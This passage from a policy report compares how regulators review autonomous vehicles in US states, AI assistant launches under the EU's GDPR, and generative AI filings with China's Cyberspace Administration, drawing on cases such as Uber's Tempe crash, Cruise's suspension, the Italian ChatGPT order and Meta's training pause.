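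The DMV then revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars. Twenty other manufacturers had permits, and Uber could have gotten one within 72 hours, according to The Drive's *California DMV Revokes Registrations for Autonomous Uber Fleet*. Instead, Uber shipped the cars to Arizona, whose governor, Doug Ducey, had spent two days on social media urging it to come, VOA reported.

This is open regulatory arbitrage. Uber was more likely avoiding the reporting duties that came with a permit, and the precedent of accepting that the rules applied to its cars at all, since a three-day wait can't have been the reason. It soon accepted both. In March 2017 the DMV gave it a permit for two Volvos and 48 backup drivers, according to KQED's *Now, Was That So Hard?*. Over the following year Uber tested about 20 Volvos in California (Automotive Fleet's *Uber Ends Autonomous Car Testing in California* (2018))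 and continued testing in Arizona.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's cars in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. She was the first pedestrian killed by a self-driving test car.

### What the investigators found

The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her earlier positions each time the label changed. It also could not predict that a pedestrian might cross outside a crosswalk. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

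Even then the car didn't brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before emergency braking to prevent sudden stops for false alarms. After the pause, the system would brake hard only if doing so could still avoid the crash completely, and by then it was too late. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. Tests and simulations suggested that Volvo's system might have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact.

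The last safeguard was the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had put two people in each car until autumn 2017, when it cut this to one so that it could run more cars. A camera recorded the operator, but managers seldom watched the footage. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators, the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, and ADOT's insufficient oversight of testing.

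The NTSB found that Arizona's light regulation contributed to the crash. It recommended that the state require an application with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the application before testing could start. It did not find that a California permit would have prevented the death, and it noted that no comprehensive study had measured whether any state's rules worked.

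Uber held a California permit on the day of the crash. The permit required trained operators who actively monitored the car. On paper, Uber met these requirements in Arizona too, since its training took at least three weeks and operators could be fired for using a phone while operating a car. The most damaging change, the removal of the second person, came about half a year after California issued the permit. A reviewer who had approved the original plan would have caught it only by asking about later changes.

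Pennsylvania's guidance of July 2018 comes closer to a rule that might have helped in Tempe. It asks companies testing above 25 mph to put a second person in the car or give a single operator enhanced training, and Uber's car was travelling at 45 mph. All six companies that applied there had to supply more information before they got a permit, so officials were reading the applications. But applying is voluntary, and Pennsylvania wrote the guidance partly in response to the Tempe crash, which made it much easier to know what to check for.

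Arizona suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber let its California permit expire at the end of the month (Los Angeles Times, 2018). In late 2019, other companies could still test in Arizona under the same rules that had applied to Uber.

### Cruise and the two Californian agencies

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, should have been a good test of whether requiring approval from two reviewers catches more problems than requiring it from one. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had permitted it to run driverless cars in San Francisco, and on 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) allowed it and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout the city at any hour. The city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before allowing expansion, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement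 on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). Just over a week after the CPUC's decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. Cruise met the DMV the next day. According to the California DMV, it failed to disclose the second movement. The DMV learned of it from another government agency and only then obtained the rest of the footage, The Drive reported. (Cruise maintained that it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting.)

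The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless testing and deployment permits on 24 October because the cars were unsafe and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The CPUC also investigated, and in 2024 Cruise agreed to pay it $112,500 over the same omission.

| | DMV | CPUC |
|---|---|---|
| Before October 2023 | Permitted driverless service, then asked Cruise to halve its fleet | Allowed paid rides at all hours despite the city's objections |
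| Told by Cruise after the crash | Not about the dragging, by the DMV's account | Not about the dragging |
| Response | Suspended both driverless permits after 22 days | Opened an investigation that ended in a payment |

The second approval added little protection here, because both agencies depended on Cruise for information and Cruise left out the same fact in what it told each. This is the shared error that undermines the Sah–Stiglitz calculation. A separate source of information helped, and it didn't need the power to approve anything. Requiring both permits did make the service simpler to stop, because losing either one was enough. This case doesn't show whether either review had earlier kept a dangerous product off the road, because when a refusal prevents a crash, there is no crash to investigate.

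### How long the companies took

| Company and state | Testing began | Driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Arizona | 2016 | October 2020 |
| Waymo, California | 2014 (first permit) | August 2023, with permission to charge |
| Waymo, Texas | 2015, later interrupted | March 2025 |
| Zoox, Nevada | 2019 | September 2025, free |
| Zoox, California | By 2018 | November 2025, free |
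| Tesla, Texas | Spring 2025 | June 2025 with an employee on board; first rides without one in January 2026 |
| Tesla, California | 562 miles logged since 2016 | None by February 2026 |

Waymo opened in Phoenix almost three years before it could charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. California's extra permits probably account for some of that gap, but Phoenix also has wide roads and dry weather, while San Francisco has steep hills, fog and heavy traffic. Waymo's experience in Texas also suggests that permits aren't the only cause of delay. The state required none, and Waymo still took about ten years to get from its first tests in Austin to paid service there. For much of that time, the technology wasn't ready or the company was concentrating on other cities.

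Zoox's two state launches were only two months apart, even though California has the stricter process. Both came soon after the federal exemption, which suggests that waiting for the exemption, or getting the vehicle ready, delayed Zoox more than either state did.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has often blamed California's rules for the company's lack of a robotaxi service there. Newsmax reported that Tesla had only the entry-level permit in February 2026 and had not applied for another. It had logged no autonomous test miles in the state since 2019. Twenty cars each driving 100 miles a day would complete the 50,000 miles for the first phase in 25 days, so the mileage rule can't explain years of waiting. More likely, Tesla wasn't ready to report its system's performance or preferred not to. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it doesn't need robotaxi permits to carry paying passengers because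 it uses human drivers with its driver-assistance software, and the state treats this as a chauffeur service.

Easier entry hasn't produced a large Tesla fleet in Texas either. When registration began there in May 2026, Tesla had 42 vehicles and Waymo 577, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026). Waymo had the larger fleet even though it had gone through California's whole process and Texas had asked for almost nothing.

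### A federal rule or state control

The best argument for a federal review is that a company runs much the same software everywhere. If all fifty states required 50,000 local miles for each phase, a company would have to drive 2.5 million miles per phase, and many of those miles would test the same things. Many states also lack the staff to assess an automated driving system. The NTSB wanted NHTSA to require safety reports from developers and evaluate them, partly to help the states. It wanted states to keep issuing permits, so its proposal amounts to cumulative review, with a national check followed by a local one.

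States can act when the federal agency doesn't, and they know their own roads. California acted against Waymo in November 2026. Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public a year earlier, but stopped them in May after its cars drove into construction zones. It filed a federal recall of the software in 3,871 vehicles and resumed freeway rides in late July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of US 101, and the next day another tried to pass police who were holding back traffic. The DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November, according to Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

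Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its other markets. One strict state therefore protected passengers in states that hadn't acted, but only because the company chose to extend the pause. A company under more financial pressure might have kept driving on freeways wherever it was still legal. The federal recall covered every state, but the cars' behaviour in November suggests that the fix was incomplete.

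Congress has tried for years to settle how federal and state governments divide the regulation of automated vehicles. In September 2017 the House of Representatives passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the vehicles' design and performance and gradually raised the exemption limit to 100,000 vehicles a year. The Senate never voted on its own version, the AV START Act. In January 2026 a House subcommittee took up a new SELF DRIVE Act, which would set the limit at 90,000 and require developers to set out the evidence that their systems are safe. The limit matters most to companies such as Zoox, whose vehicles have no manual controls.

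The effect of a preemption law would depend on what replaced the state rules. If NHTSA had to review each system before launch, the country would move to single-body review. If Congress barred state performance rules and let developers keep certifying themselves, California's permit reviews would lose much of their force, and no other review would replace them.

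## AI assistants in Europe: launches held back over data protection

Companies can release a chat assistant to the public in the European Union without an authority's approval, but Google and Meta postponed launches there after a data protection authority questioned their plans. The authority's influence comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which covers assistants because developers train them on text about real people and process what users type.

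### How a privacy law can delay a launch

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a company to write a data protection impact assessment before it uses personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The assessment describes how the company will use the data, the risks to people, and the measures that will reduce them. If a high risk remains despite the measures, Article 36 requires the company to consult its data protection authority before it starts. The authority has eight weeks to give written advice, can extend this by six weeks, and can also prohibit the planned use.

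The company itself judges how much risk remains, so it can launch without consulting anyone if it thinks it has dealt with the problem. Legally, this is a weaker check than required approval. But a large company that ignores an authority's doubts risks an order to stop and a fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover, so an informal question from the authority can delay a launch almost as effectively as a refusal.

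A company with its main or only EU establishment in one country deals with that country's data protection authority on matters that affect several countries, as the Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026), a court in Rome, explained in a judgment on ChatGPT. For Google, Meta and many other American technology companies, this "lead authority" is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). The lead authority must show its draft decisions to the other authorities concerned, which have four weeks to object. If the authorities can't agree, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), on which all the national authorities sit, decides by vote. In an emergency, an authority can act alone on its own territory for up to three months under Article 66.

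A company with no establishment in the EU has no lead authority, and every national authority can act against it within its own country. Under the GDPR, some companies therefore face something close to single-body review, while others face territorial review. A company can move from the second group to the first by setting up a subsidiary in the EU.

### Google Bard and the missing assessment

Google first opened its assistant Bard in the United States and Britain in March 2023, according to TechPowerUp (2023). In May it announced a "worldwide" expansion that left out the EU, Neowin reported. In June it told the DPC it meant to launch in the EU that week. The DPC's deputy commissioner, Graham Doyle, replied publicly that his office had seen no detailed briefing, impact assessment or supporting documents, according to Silicon Republic. Google postponed the launch, and the DPC sent it a detailed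 list of questions, The Independent reported.

Bard opened in the EU on 13 July, just under four months after its first launch. By then Google had explained more about how it used people's data and let users opt out of some uses, according to Akin Gump's *Google announced it would roll out its AI chatbot, Bard* (2023). The changes the DPC described affected what users were told and could refuse, and had little to do with the quality or safety of Bard's answers.

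The DPC's intervention explains only about the last month of the gap. Until then, Google had chosen to keep Bard out of the EU, perhaps because it expected such questions. Fortune (2023) noted that Brazil, which has a similar privacy law, got Bard on the same day as the EU. But language may also explain the delay, since Google's *Bard’s latest update* announced support for more than 40 languages that day, including German and Spanish.

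Britain had nearly the same data protection law as the EU at the time, but British users had Bard from the start. The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, asked Google for its impact assessments, which the DPC also wanted, on 15 June (ICO (2023)). That was almost three months after the launch and in the same week as the DPC's public complaint. The text of the law therefore can't fully explain why Google waited in the EU but not in Britain.

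The Irish review also seems to have left open whether Google should have carried out an impact assessment before it used Europeans' data to develop PaLM 2, the model behind Bard. The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) started a formal inquiry into that question in September 2024 (*Data Protection Commission launches inquiry into Google AI model*, DPC, 2024). Bard had been open to Europeans for 14 months by then. The DPC had probably looked more closely at the service than at how Google trained the model.

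### Italy acts alone against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

OpenAI released ChatGPT in Italy in November 2022, at the same time as in most other countries. It had no establishment in the EU and so no lead authority. On 20 March 2023 a data breach exposed some users' conversations and payment information. Ten days later the Italian authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy (Liguori and Foco, 2023, *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation*). OpenAI then closed the service to Italian users.

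On 12 April, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali published *ChatGPT* (2023), which set out its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and give people a way to correct or erase false statements about them. It could no longer cite its contract with users as the legal basis for training on their data, and had to rely on consent or "legitimate interests" instead. A company that relies on legitimate interests needs no consent, but it must show that its purpose is legitimate, that it needs the data, and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. OpenAI also had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data.

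ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, after about four weeks. According to Lewis Silkin (2023), OpenAI had added an information page for users and non-users. It had also added ways for people to keep their data out of training, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT reinstated in Italy, but OpenAI still under review* (2023). At first, new users only had to declare that they were adults, and OpenAI had until 30 September to introduce actual age verification.

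The rest of the EU never lost access, and none of the other authorities that investigated copied the Italian order. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts that authorities in Spain, France, Poland and several German states opened investigations, and that the EDPB set up a task force to coordinate them.

The Garante moved even faster against DeepSeek, a Chinese assistant that millions of people downloaded within days of its release. On 28 January 2025 it sent the two companies behind the service questions to answer within 20 days (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, 2025). They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called this "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered them to stop processing Italian users' data (Garante per la protezione dei dati personali,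 2025).

That order was still in force in March 2026 and has not led to any change in the product. OpenAI wanted its Italian users back and agreed to most of the conditions within a month, but a regulator has much less leverage over a company that denies being in the market.

### Meta's assistant and Meta's training data

Meta unveiled its assistant, Meta AI, in the United States in September 2023, according to The News International (2025). It reached the EU about 18 months later, in March 2025. For part of that time, Meta and the DPC were discussing the related question of whether Meta could train its models on what Europeans post on Facebook and Instagram.

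Meta told the DPC in March 2024 that it planned to use adults' public posts, on the basis of legitimate interests. Training was due to start on 26 June. Meta had already sent Europeans more than two billion notifications and emails with a link to an objection form, according to Fratta (2024), in *Building AI Technology for Europeans in a Transparent and Responsible Way*. But on 14 June it announced a pause, which the DPC had requested on behalf of the other European authorities. The pause lasted 347 days:

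| Period | Days | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June to 4 September 2024 | 82 | The DPC and Meta continue their discussions |
| 4 September to 17 December 2024 | 104 | The EDPB prepares a common opinion at the DPC's request |
| 17 December 2024 to 27 May 2025 | 161 | Meta revises its plan, authorities comment, users receive notice |

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists what Meta changed. Users got clearer notices, more time, and a simpler objection form that worked inside the apps and in every country. Meta also updated its risk assessments and its measures to remove identifying details, filter the training data and screen the model's output. The DPC asked for a report on how well these safeguards worked, due in October 2025, several months after training began.

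Under both Meta's original proposal and the final conditions, Meta could train on adults' public posts without asking for consent, and people who disliked this had to object. The DPC made it easier to object, but the Cross-Border Data Forum's view that the final conditions "bore little resemblance" to the original proposal seems too strong.

Meta blamed the pause for its assistant's absence from Europe. Fratta wrote in June 2024 that without local data Meta could offer Europeans only "a second-rate experience", and therefore couldn't launch. But Meta's *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) announced the European launch two months before the training started, so Meta could evidently launch something without the posts. The first version offered only chat, in six languages, so Meta may have lowered its ambitions while it waited.

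### Hamburg's objections and the limits of urgent action

Some authorities doubted whether Meta's plan was legal. In June 2024, Hamburg's data protection commissioner (HmbBfDI) considered the legal basis an open question (HmbBfDI (2024)). In May 2025, when the DPC was ready to let training go ahead, Hamburg sent Meta a letter that could have led to an urgent order under Article 66. Such an order might have stopped the training in Germany for up to three months, according to *Meta could be asked by Hamburg DPA to pause AI training* (Brandstätter (2025)).

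Meanwhile, a consumer organisation had asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne for an injunction against Meta. The court refused on 23 May (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Four days later, on the day training was due to begin, the Hamburg authority dropped its procedure. According to Digital Policy Alert, the other German authorities agreed to this, and the aim was a consistent European approach. Hamburg's commissioner, Thomas Fuchs, told Computer Weekly that he still thought the training should stop and expected the EU's highest court to decide the matter eventually.

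Hamburg's retreat suggests that it is hard for a dissenting authority to use Article 66 against a lead authority. A three-month ban in one country would have had limited effect, since Meta could have trained the model on other users' posts and added the German ones later. A temporary block is a much stronger threat to a service such as ChatGPT, which immediately loses its users in the country that blocks it.

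### Opinion 28/2024

Disagreement among authorities caused the 104-day wait in the middle of Meta's pause. In its *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* (2024), the Irish Data Protection Commission wrote that authorities disagreed on key questions about AI models and had not reached a common position. It asked the board for one so that complaints from across the EU would end in similar decisions. The board had 14 weeks to respond, including an extension for complexity, and used all but three days.

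The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) addresses three main issues, including whether a model trained on personal data still contains personal data. The GDPR does not apply to a truly anonymous model, but the EDPB rejected the view that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or of getting the data through ordinary queries, is insignificant.

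The EDPB also accepted that a developer may rely on legitimate interests if it has a legitimate purpose, needs to process the data to achieve it, and people's rights and interests do not outweigh that purpose. The balance depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and a company can strengthen its case with extra safeguards. Meta's longer notice period and better objection form fit that advice well.

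The last issue was whether a model trained unlawfully can still be used lawfully. If the model still holds personal data, authorities must judge case by case whether the original breach makes its later use unlawful. A different company that deploys the model should check how the developer obtained the data. But if the developer has since made the model anonymous, the breach should not affect its later operation.

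These answers help authorities ask the same questions more than reach the same conclusions. Two authorities could still apply the same test to Meta's posts and disagree about what a user in 2012 expected, as the Irish and Hamburg authorities in effect did five months later. Even so, the answers made it harder to argue that training without consent is always illegal, and Meta submitted its revised plan after the opinion came out.

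### What caused the gaps

| Product | First launch elsewhere | EU launch | Gap | Time that followed an authority's request or order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | Same time | None | About 4 weeks, in Italy only |
| Bard | March 2023 | July 2023 | Just under 4 months | About 1 month |
| Meta AI | September 2023 | March 2025 | About 18 months | At most 9 months |
| Apple Intelligence (iPhone) | October 2024 | March 2025 | About 5 months | None known |
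| DeepSeek | January 2025 | Same time | None | Italy only, since 30 January 2025 |

For Meta AI, nine months is a generous upper limit, because the DPC had asked Meta to delay training, not the assistant. The other half of the gap came before the pause, and Meta has explained it only in general terms, citing the complexity of European regulation. TechCentral.ie names the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act as well as the GDPR, and reports that Meta disabled some features to comply. The same rollout covered Serbia, where none of these laws applied, so Meta was probably planning for Europe as one region.

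In June 2024 Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features from European iPhones and blamed the Digital Markets Act, which requires the largest platforms to open some of their functions to competitors. Apple said this could force it to weaken users' privacy and security. European Mac owners could use the same features in American English from that autumn. The GDPR covers both Macs and iPhones, but the EU had designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the Digital Markets Act and not the Mac's. This difference fits Apple's explanation and makes data protection an unlikely cause, though Apple also had an interest in making the competition law look harmful.

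The only delay clearly caused by disagreement among authorities was therefore the 104 days spent on the opinion, which held up training more than any product. Questions from a single authority delayed Bard by a month, and an order from a single authority blocked ChatGPT. The longest periods in the table involved choices by companies that nobody had formally stopped.

### Do companies choose Ireland for a lenient reviewer?

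The location of a company's main European office determines its lead authority for the whole EU. Critics have long accused technology companies of choosing that location to get a mild regulator. The trade publication PPC Land repeats a version of the charge in which companies went to Dublin for its low taxes and came under the Irish regulator as a result. If tax was the reason, this isn't regulatory arbitrage in the strict sense, but the effect on scrutiny could be much the same.

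The best evidence that the DPC was lenient predates AI assistants. The DPC was prepared to accept Meta's argument that its contract with users allowed it to show them personalised advertising. Other authorities objected, the EDPB overruled the DPC, and in January 2023 the DPC fined Meta €390 million. A company that chose Ireland for its lenient regulator would have gained less than it hoped, because other authorities could still object.

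The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) has a mixed record on AI. It let Meta proceed when Hamburg wanted to stop the company. But it held up Bard, and in August 2024 it went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training its assistant Grok on Europeans' posts. X agreed to suspend its use of the posts, and no lead authority had used such powers before, according to the DPC's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). However, X had been processing the posts since 7 May, so this check came after the fact.

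OpenAI's move to Ireland had larger consequences. It formed an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the Italian order, so the order can't have prompted it. The DPC recognised the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had formally charged OpenAI with breaking the GDPR. In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million for breaches around ChatGPT's launch, including training without an established legal basis.

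The Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken the law. The Garante had argued that it could still punish breaches that had ended before Ireland became the lead authority. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 EDPB opinion under which a pending case passes to the new lead authority unless there is already a final decision. The court added that competence should not depend on first deciding whether a breach had ended, which is often disputed.

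In *Establish, Then Escape?*, Christakis and Monga (2026) argue that this opens a gap in enforcement. They doubt that Ireland can punish conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment, and if it can't, no authority can. They also point to DeepSeek, which about a dozen authorities are investigating separately. On the court's reasoning, DeepSeek could set up a subsidiary shortly before the first fine and move every pending case away from the authority that had built it.

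The danger is real, but it depends on whether the new lead authority finishes the case, which is untested. The EDPB opinion assumes that it can, and several authorities had already sent Ireland their files on OpenAI. By March 2026, however, no other authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch. If Ireland never issues one, a company could reasonably conclude that it is safer to launch first and set up in the EU later, though it would still risk a sudden national block while it had no lead authority.

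In December 2021, before any of the AI cases, the European Commission rejected the broader charge against Ireland. Members of the European Parliament had asked it to take legal action over the DPC's enforcement, and the justice commissioner, Didier Reynders, replied that it had no evidence that Ireland was breaking the rules. In 2023 the Commission agreed to collect regular reports from national authorities on their large cross-border investigations, which at least makes stalled cases easier to spot.

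It also proposed a regulation on cross-border procedure, which was still under negotiation in February 2025, according to Verfassungsblog (2025). The EU adopted it that November, and it will apply from April 2027. A lead authority will normally have 15 months to investigate and submit a draft decision, with up to 12 more for complex cases, and must share its view of the main issues with the other authorities early on. These rules should help with slow complaints, but they would have had little effect on Bard or Meta AI, because the DPC dealt with both through informal talks before launch, which the new deadlines do not cover.

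## Generative AI services in China: filing with a central regulator

A company that wants to open a chatbot to the public in China must first file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator. The CAC can test the product before launch, and in practice the company has to wait until the CAC is satisfied. The company applies through the CAC's office in its province, so a single body still handles the review.

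### How a filing became an approval

Article 17 of the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) requires providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. For the filing, the article refers to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which gave companies ten working days after launch to file, so on paper the duty looks like a notification.

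The process turned out to be stricter in practice. For *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous analyst Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through it. They described two parallel systems. The old algorithm filing is largely a formality, but public-facing generative products also go through a separate filing for large models, in which the authorities test the model themselves.

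Scholars disagree about whether the filing amounts to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang cites lawyers who observed that many firms merely register their assessments with local offices and need no licence. Matt Sheehan describes the process as close to licensing, because regulators don't accept a filing until they are satisfied with the model. The interviews fit Sheehan's account better, so in practice the filing works as an approval.

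### From self-assessment to the public list

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai has fine-tuned an open model to make a tutoring chatbot. It normally completes the ordinary algorithm filing, then tests its data and model and writes a security self-assessment. The self-assessment can run to more than 100 pages, according to ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*. The start-up also submits its user agreement, data-labelling rules, list of blocked keywords and test questions.

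All of this goes to the CAC's Shanghai office, along with test accounts that let officials question the chatbot. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC passes the testing to outside agencies. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the start-up adjusts the model and tries again, sometimes several times. The central CAC also reviews the filing. Once the filing is accepted, the provincial office announces it and the central CAC adds it to a national list that it updates periodically.

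It is unclear how the provincial and central levels divide the work. Some of Bit Wise's sources said that provincial offices run their own tests, while others said that they only forward documents, and practice may differ by province. Review is cumulative where both levels test the model, but a province that only forwards the file adds a step without adding scrutiny.

One lawyer said that a company can't really fail the filing process. A company that doesn't pass keeps changing its model and resubmitting it, perhaps for a long time. The government publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate.

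### What the tests require

The current tests come from the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in force since 1 November 2025. It lists 31 risks in five groups and asks each company to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with a minimum number for each risk:

| Group | Risks | Minimum questions per risk | Minimum for the group |
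|---|---|---|---|
| Content contrary to "socialist core values" | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 50 | 450 |
| Commercial violations, such as copyright infringement | 5 | 20 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, including privacy | 7 | 20 | 140 |
| Inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services | 2 | 20 | 40 |

The group on socialist values includes subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. The minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company decides how to distribute the remaining questions.

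Human testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the bank and judge the model's answers. A second check uses keyword filters and classifiers on the answers to at least 1,000 questions from the bank. In both checks, at least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks.

A company could pass this test by making its model refuse anything sensitive, so the standard also requires a test of refusals. The company writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. Testers draw at least 300 from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions drawn from the first set and no more than 5% of those from the second. For a general chatbot, the questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects.

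The 90% threshold applies to all the risks together, so the number of questions on each risk matters. If a bank of 2,000 questions has only the minimum 140 on people's rights, a model could fail all of those and still score about 93% by answering everything else safely. If it instead failed all 400 questions on socialist values, it would score about 80% and fail. The company also writes the questions itself, so the best safeguard against an easy question bank is the officials' own testing, but they haven't published their questions.

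Some of the checks on training data are stricter. A company may not use a source if more than 5% of the sampled content is illegal or "unhealthy". Testers also examine at least 4,000 training items for personal information, and each item that contains any needs the person's consent or another legal basis. Read literally, this rule means that one scraped post with personal information and no legal basis is enough to fail the check. The American translators of the State Administration for Market Regulation text doubt that the stricter measures are enforceable, given fierce competition among Chinese developers.

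Some of those developers, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, helped to write the standard, alongside universities and state bodies. It developed from a technical document of February 2024, also translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. In that document, the keyword list and question banks came under "requirements". In the 2025 standard, these appear in an appendix "for reference", although the 90% threshold remains in the main text.

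### Registration for products built on a filed model

A company that only connects its product to a model already on the list can register the product with the provincial office instead of completing a full filing. The consultancy Tech Jacks Solutions describes this route as having no national review. The Shanghai start-up could have used it if it had called Alibaba's filed model unchanged, but it fine-tuned the model, which counts as developing one.

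Registration is a form of reliance, since the provincial office examines only what the new product adds to the filed model. This avoids much repeated testing when hundreds of customer-service bots run on the same few models. But Kalkar and colleagues' warning about changed configurations also applies here. A company can instruct an unmodified model to play a romantic companion, and the original tests may reveal little about how it then treats a lonely teenager.

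The CAC is more cautious about products that depend on services based abroad, partly because those services often lack the content controls that China requires, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

A developer's own updates get even lighter treatment. Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 registry records in *China's AI Landscape* found that the registry lists model families, not versions. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, share a single entry. The standard calls for companies to repeat their internal assessment after an important update and keep the records. Companies also check their own updates under an American change control plan for medical software, but there the FDA approves the test plan beforehand. Regulators stay in contact with companies after launch, according to Bit Wise, so they may still notice when a new version has problems.

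### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The numbers have grown quickly since the rules took effect in August 2023:

| Date | Services filed, running total | Products registered, running total |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | More than 40 | |
| August 2024 | 190 | |
| End of 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| End of 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| End of February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| End of April 2026 | 868 | 530 |

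The earliest figure comes from The Decoder's *China's AI boom continues as 40 new models clear regulatory hurdles* and the next from Bit Wise. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and that year's additions, from which the 2024 totals follow. The 2026 totals add the new entries in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Digital Policy Alert's later notice. (The figure of 6,000 that often appears in the press also includes the easier algorithm filings.)

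There are no comparable official statistics on waiting times. Qian's estimate of two to five months for a developed model, and two to three for a product that uses one unchanged, is probably the most useful. Qian doesn't explain how the estimate was made, but the registry offers some indirect support. New deployments surged about three months after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and new models about six months after. The six-month gap is plausible if developers needed time to build the models first.

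Tech Jacks Solutions estimates that a full filing takes three to six months. A vendor who prepares filings for a fee told ChinaTalk that the review takes about four months, "depending on the local review timeline". Vendors gain from making the process sound slow and difficult, but this vendor's estimate falls within Qian's range. A company that is refused and has to start again may need a year. All these estimates mainly describe companies that succeed, so the average for all applicants must be longer.

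Even so, the wait is much shorter than for a European medical device certificate and roughly similar to an American 510(k) clearance.

### Do companies choose their province?

Beijing is the only one of the three largest centres with a published average filing time. Officials there said in February 2026 that one-on-one guidance had cut it from four months to two, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). They didn't say what date they count from. If the guidance happens before a company formally submits its file, some of the reduction may be waiting time that the average no longer includes. Without figures for Shanghai and Guangdong, we can't tell whether Beijing is faster, although the vendor's remark suggests that speed varies.

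Filings are concentrated in a few provinces. Qian found that five account for over 80% of the models and deployments. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) claims that the capital has 30% of the country's filed models. By the end of February, Beijing's 216 models made up about 27% of the cumulative national total.

Talent and existing industry explain much of this, but local rewards for filing matter too. Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan between 2023 and 2025, and dozens of cities in the five provinces pay between 500,000 and 5 million yuan per filing. Vendors quoted ChinaTalk between 15,000 and 80,000 yuan to prepare a filing, so even the smallest of these rewards is more than six times the highest quote. However, companies can't count on the money, because many schemes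 require local incorporation or a minimum model size, or award it by competition.

Qian suspects that some entries are "geographic arbitrage". If so, the companies are choosing a place for its subsidies rather than for a lenient reviewer. A lenient provincial office would be of limited help with a full filing because the central CAC also has to accept the model. It could help more with registration, where the province decides alone, but no published evidence shows that companies choose provinces for leniency.

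The subsidies may affect the reviewers as well. Chinese local governments have a political reason to please developers, since many of them cite the number of filed models as a sign of innovation, much as European notified bodies have a commercial reason to please manufacturers. Beijing's guidance helped 54 models through filing, and may have improved the models themselves or only their paperwork.

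### A burden for some companies and a routine for others

The case that filing holds companies back is strongest for small firms. A student start-up faces the same requirements as Alibaba but is less able to afford months without a product. Bit Wise suggests that some developers may sell to businesses instead, or launch abroad while they wait. The New York Times' *Move Fast, but Obey the Rules* says Chinese firms have to race foreign rivals under extra constraints.

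The Chinese news outlet 36Kr estimated that only about 45% of the country's 305 models had completed filing by May 2024. Slow review may not be the only reason, because academic institutions had built 60 of the 305 and may never have meant to release them.

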